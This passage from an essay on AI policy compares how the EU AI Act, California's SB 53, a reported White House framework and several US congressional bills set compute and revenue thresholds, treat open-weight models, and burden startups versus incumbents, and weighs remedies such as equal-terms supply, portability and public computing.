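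This relies on the safeguards working. If monitoring prevents only half of the harm, opening the API in the first month adds 150 units of harm and 70 of benefit, and the developer should wait two months before selling even API access. Real developers don't have such numbers. They also count their own revenue, while much of the harm falls on other people, so they may widen access too early. But a developer that profits from keeping its model closed may hold back the weights for too long.

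### Whom do the rules burden?

Legislators have mostly used thresholds to try to avoid burdening startups. A common one is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate that number in advance.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers who publish a model under a free licence are exempt from supplying some of the technical documentation that closed developers must give regulators and customers, but only if the model is below that threshold. Even then, they must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

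California's law SB 53 starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times as many. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. During the bill's passage, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the public can read the reports, whereas the EU's similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

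SB 53 treats open and closed models alike. It also uses a version of marginal risk, excluding risks from information that anyone could find in similar form without a foundation model. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

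The Trump administration chose a different exemption, for open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration's voluntary framework for testing cybersecurity risks would cover the best American models but not open-weight ones. It cited three people familiar with the policy, which the White House had not yet published. The exemption would help startups that build on open models, but the framework would not cover the only models that nobody can withdraw after a bad test result.

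Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

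The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size in more detail than California does. A "large" frontier developer is one that has taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. It must publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit each year. A "very large" one has taken in over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. An approved outside organisation must also assess how well it controls catastrophic risks. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

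| Rule | Who has the heaviest duties | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Exempt from some documentation below that line |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as closed models |
| White House framework, as reported in August 2026 | Leading American developers, voluntarily | Exempt |
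| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |

The July text of FRONTIER comes closest to a law about widening access in steps. It lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the company already sells the model. Its test for a developer's precautions is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as in the delay example.

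### Do safety rules entrench incumbents?

Critics often accuse large companies of supporting safety rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. Mishcon de Reya considers this a fair worry and thinks exemptions based on a model's abilities are the right answer, as long as AI laboratories don't set the thresholds alone.

The cost of reaching a threshold shows roughly which startups it could affect. Suppose a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible rate for one of Nvidia's B300s. Reaching California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $200 million at the November rental price of $7.19 an hour. The invoice app's founders will never spend nearly that much, and neither will most startups that train small models. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost about $20 million, which a well-funded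 startup could afford.

It is less clear how SB 53 treats a startup that adapts someone else's frontier model. The law counts the computing power used for both the original training and later changes, so a company like Cursor might become a frontier developer by retraining a large open model. Its duties would still be light if its revenue were below $500 million.

SB 53 therefore puts most of its costs on the incumbents, the opposite of the charge. The charge is more plausible for companies that want to compete at the frontier. Suppose a yearly audit costs $10 million. A developer with about $17 million in yearly revenue that just qualifies as "large" under the July version of FRONTIER would spend 60 percent of its revenue on the audit. But the same company spends at least $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add only 3 percent to its costs. That increase would rarely decide whether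 a company could compete.

Waiting for permission could hurt more. If a new developer spends $20 million a month and a licence takes six months, the delay costs it $120 million before it sells anything, while an established company can keep selling its older models. An article in Lawfare warns that when standards are unclear, passing a review may depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety. Large companies can afford more lobbyists. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so the bill might at least make the process more predictable.

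Liability could also favour incumbents. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers and buy insurance, but the developer of an open model might have to pay for harm caused by thousands of copies it cannot monitor. A small company could reasonably decide not to publish its weights, which would leave startups with fewer models to choose from even though the law placed no duty on them directly.

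Exemptions also create a safety problem. A threshold based on computing power covers only models at the frontier, but Toner argues that any given ability becomes cheaper to reach over time. Training a model that can design cyberattacks might take 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 but a tenth as many in 2028, and its developer would then be exempt. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it requires a yearly review of its definitions. The July version of FRONTIER would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them.

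A threshold based on abilities would fix this, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is exempt. One solution is a cheap standard test for every strong model, followed by an expensive one only for those that do well at dangerous tasks. This would address the safety case's claim that early systems can do great harm, because regulators would look for the harmful ability itself. A model meant for open release might still have to stay private if it failed.

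Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the government would get emergency powers almost at once. At the recent pace, a new ability could become free to download less than nine months after it first appears. The Act's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" and would let states go further, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

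### Measures aimed at gatekeepers

Safety laws don't require a model developer to treat its customers fairly. Four other kinds of measure would either require this or make startups less dependent on the developer. All four address the claim, made in the economic case, that a gatekeeper has the power and the motive to suppress variety.

The most direct option is a duty to supply competitors on the same terms as everyone else. The EU's order that Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants applies this duty to a sales channel. For models, an equal price for all outside customers would not be enough. In the earlier example, the invoice startup paid $6 a month per plumber for a model that cost its developer $2 to run, while the developer sold its own invoice app for $10. A stricter rule would make the developer count the same $6 as a cost of its own app. With $5 of other costs, the developer would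 have to charge at least $11 for its app or cut the startup's price to $5.

Such a duty can raise prices for customers, as it would here if the developer chose $11. It is also slow to enforce. Meta's competitors waited nearly five months after the ban for the EU's order. The duty also conflicts with restricted release, because a developer must be able to refuse a dangerous customer. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for refusing customers, but they wouldn't help much when only the developer understands the dangers of a new ability.

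*Portability* means that a customer can take its data, instructions and tests to another supplier without rebuilding its product. In the earlier example, a supplier could charge a company that used a billion tokens up to $23 per million, because switching would cost the company $20,000. If common standards cut that cost to $5,000, the limit would fall to $8. Portability helps only if there is a second supplier worth moving to, and the customer still can't take a customised version that exists only on the first developer's computers. Forcing developers to publish more of their technology is a different remedy and could in some cases raise the first supplier's price.

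Governments could also limit contract terms that forbid customers from building competing products. A reasonable rule might let the invoice app's founders train a small model on their own customers' notes and corrected invoices, but still forbid large-scale copying of a general model. The boundary would be hard to draw by counting requests, because a popular app can send as many as a distillation campaign. The new model's purpose and breadth would be better guides. Shevlane counts limits on copying among the controls that keep a restricted model safe, so regulators would need to keep those limits for dangerous abilities.

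Public computing power would ease a different shortage. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. The cluster could let researchers and founders try things they can't now afford, which supports the claim that cheaper tools lead to more experiments. At November's rental price, $100 million would pay for about 1,600 B300 chips for a year. A hundred startups could have 16 each, enough to adapt and test many models. Even if one company used them all, it would reach only about half of California's threshold for a frontier model. But free chips wouldn't bring startups customers or open a channel like WhatsApp to them.

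A public cluster could also run the central service Shevlane suggested, which would host restricted models from many developers and decide by common standards who may use which ones. Small developers could then offer controlled access without building their own systems, and a startup refused by the service would at least know that a competitor hadn't made the decision. But startups would depend on the service as they now depend on a supplier, and keeping many developers' strongest models together would make it an obvious target for thieves.
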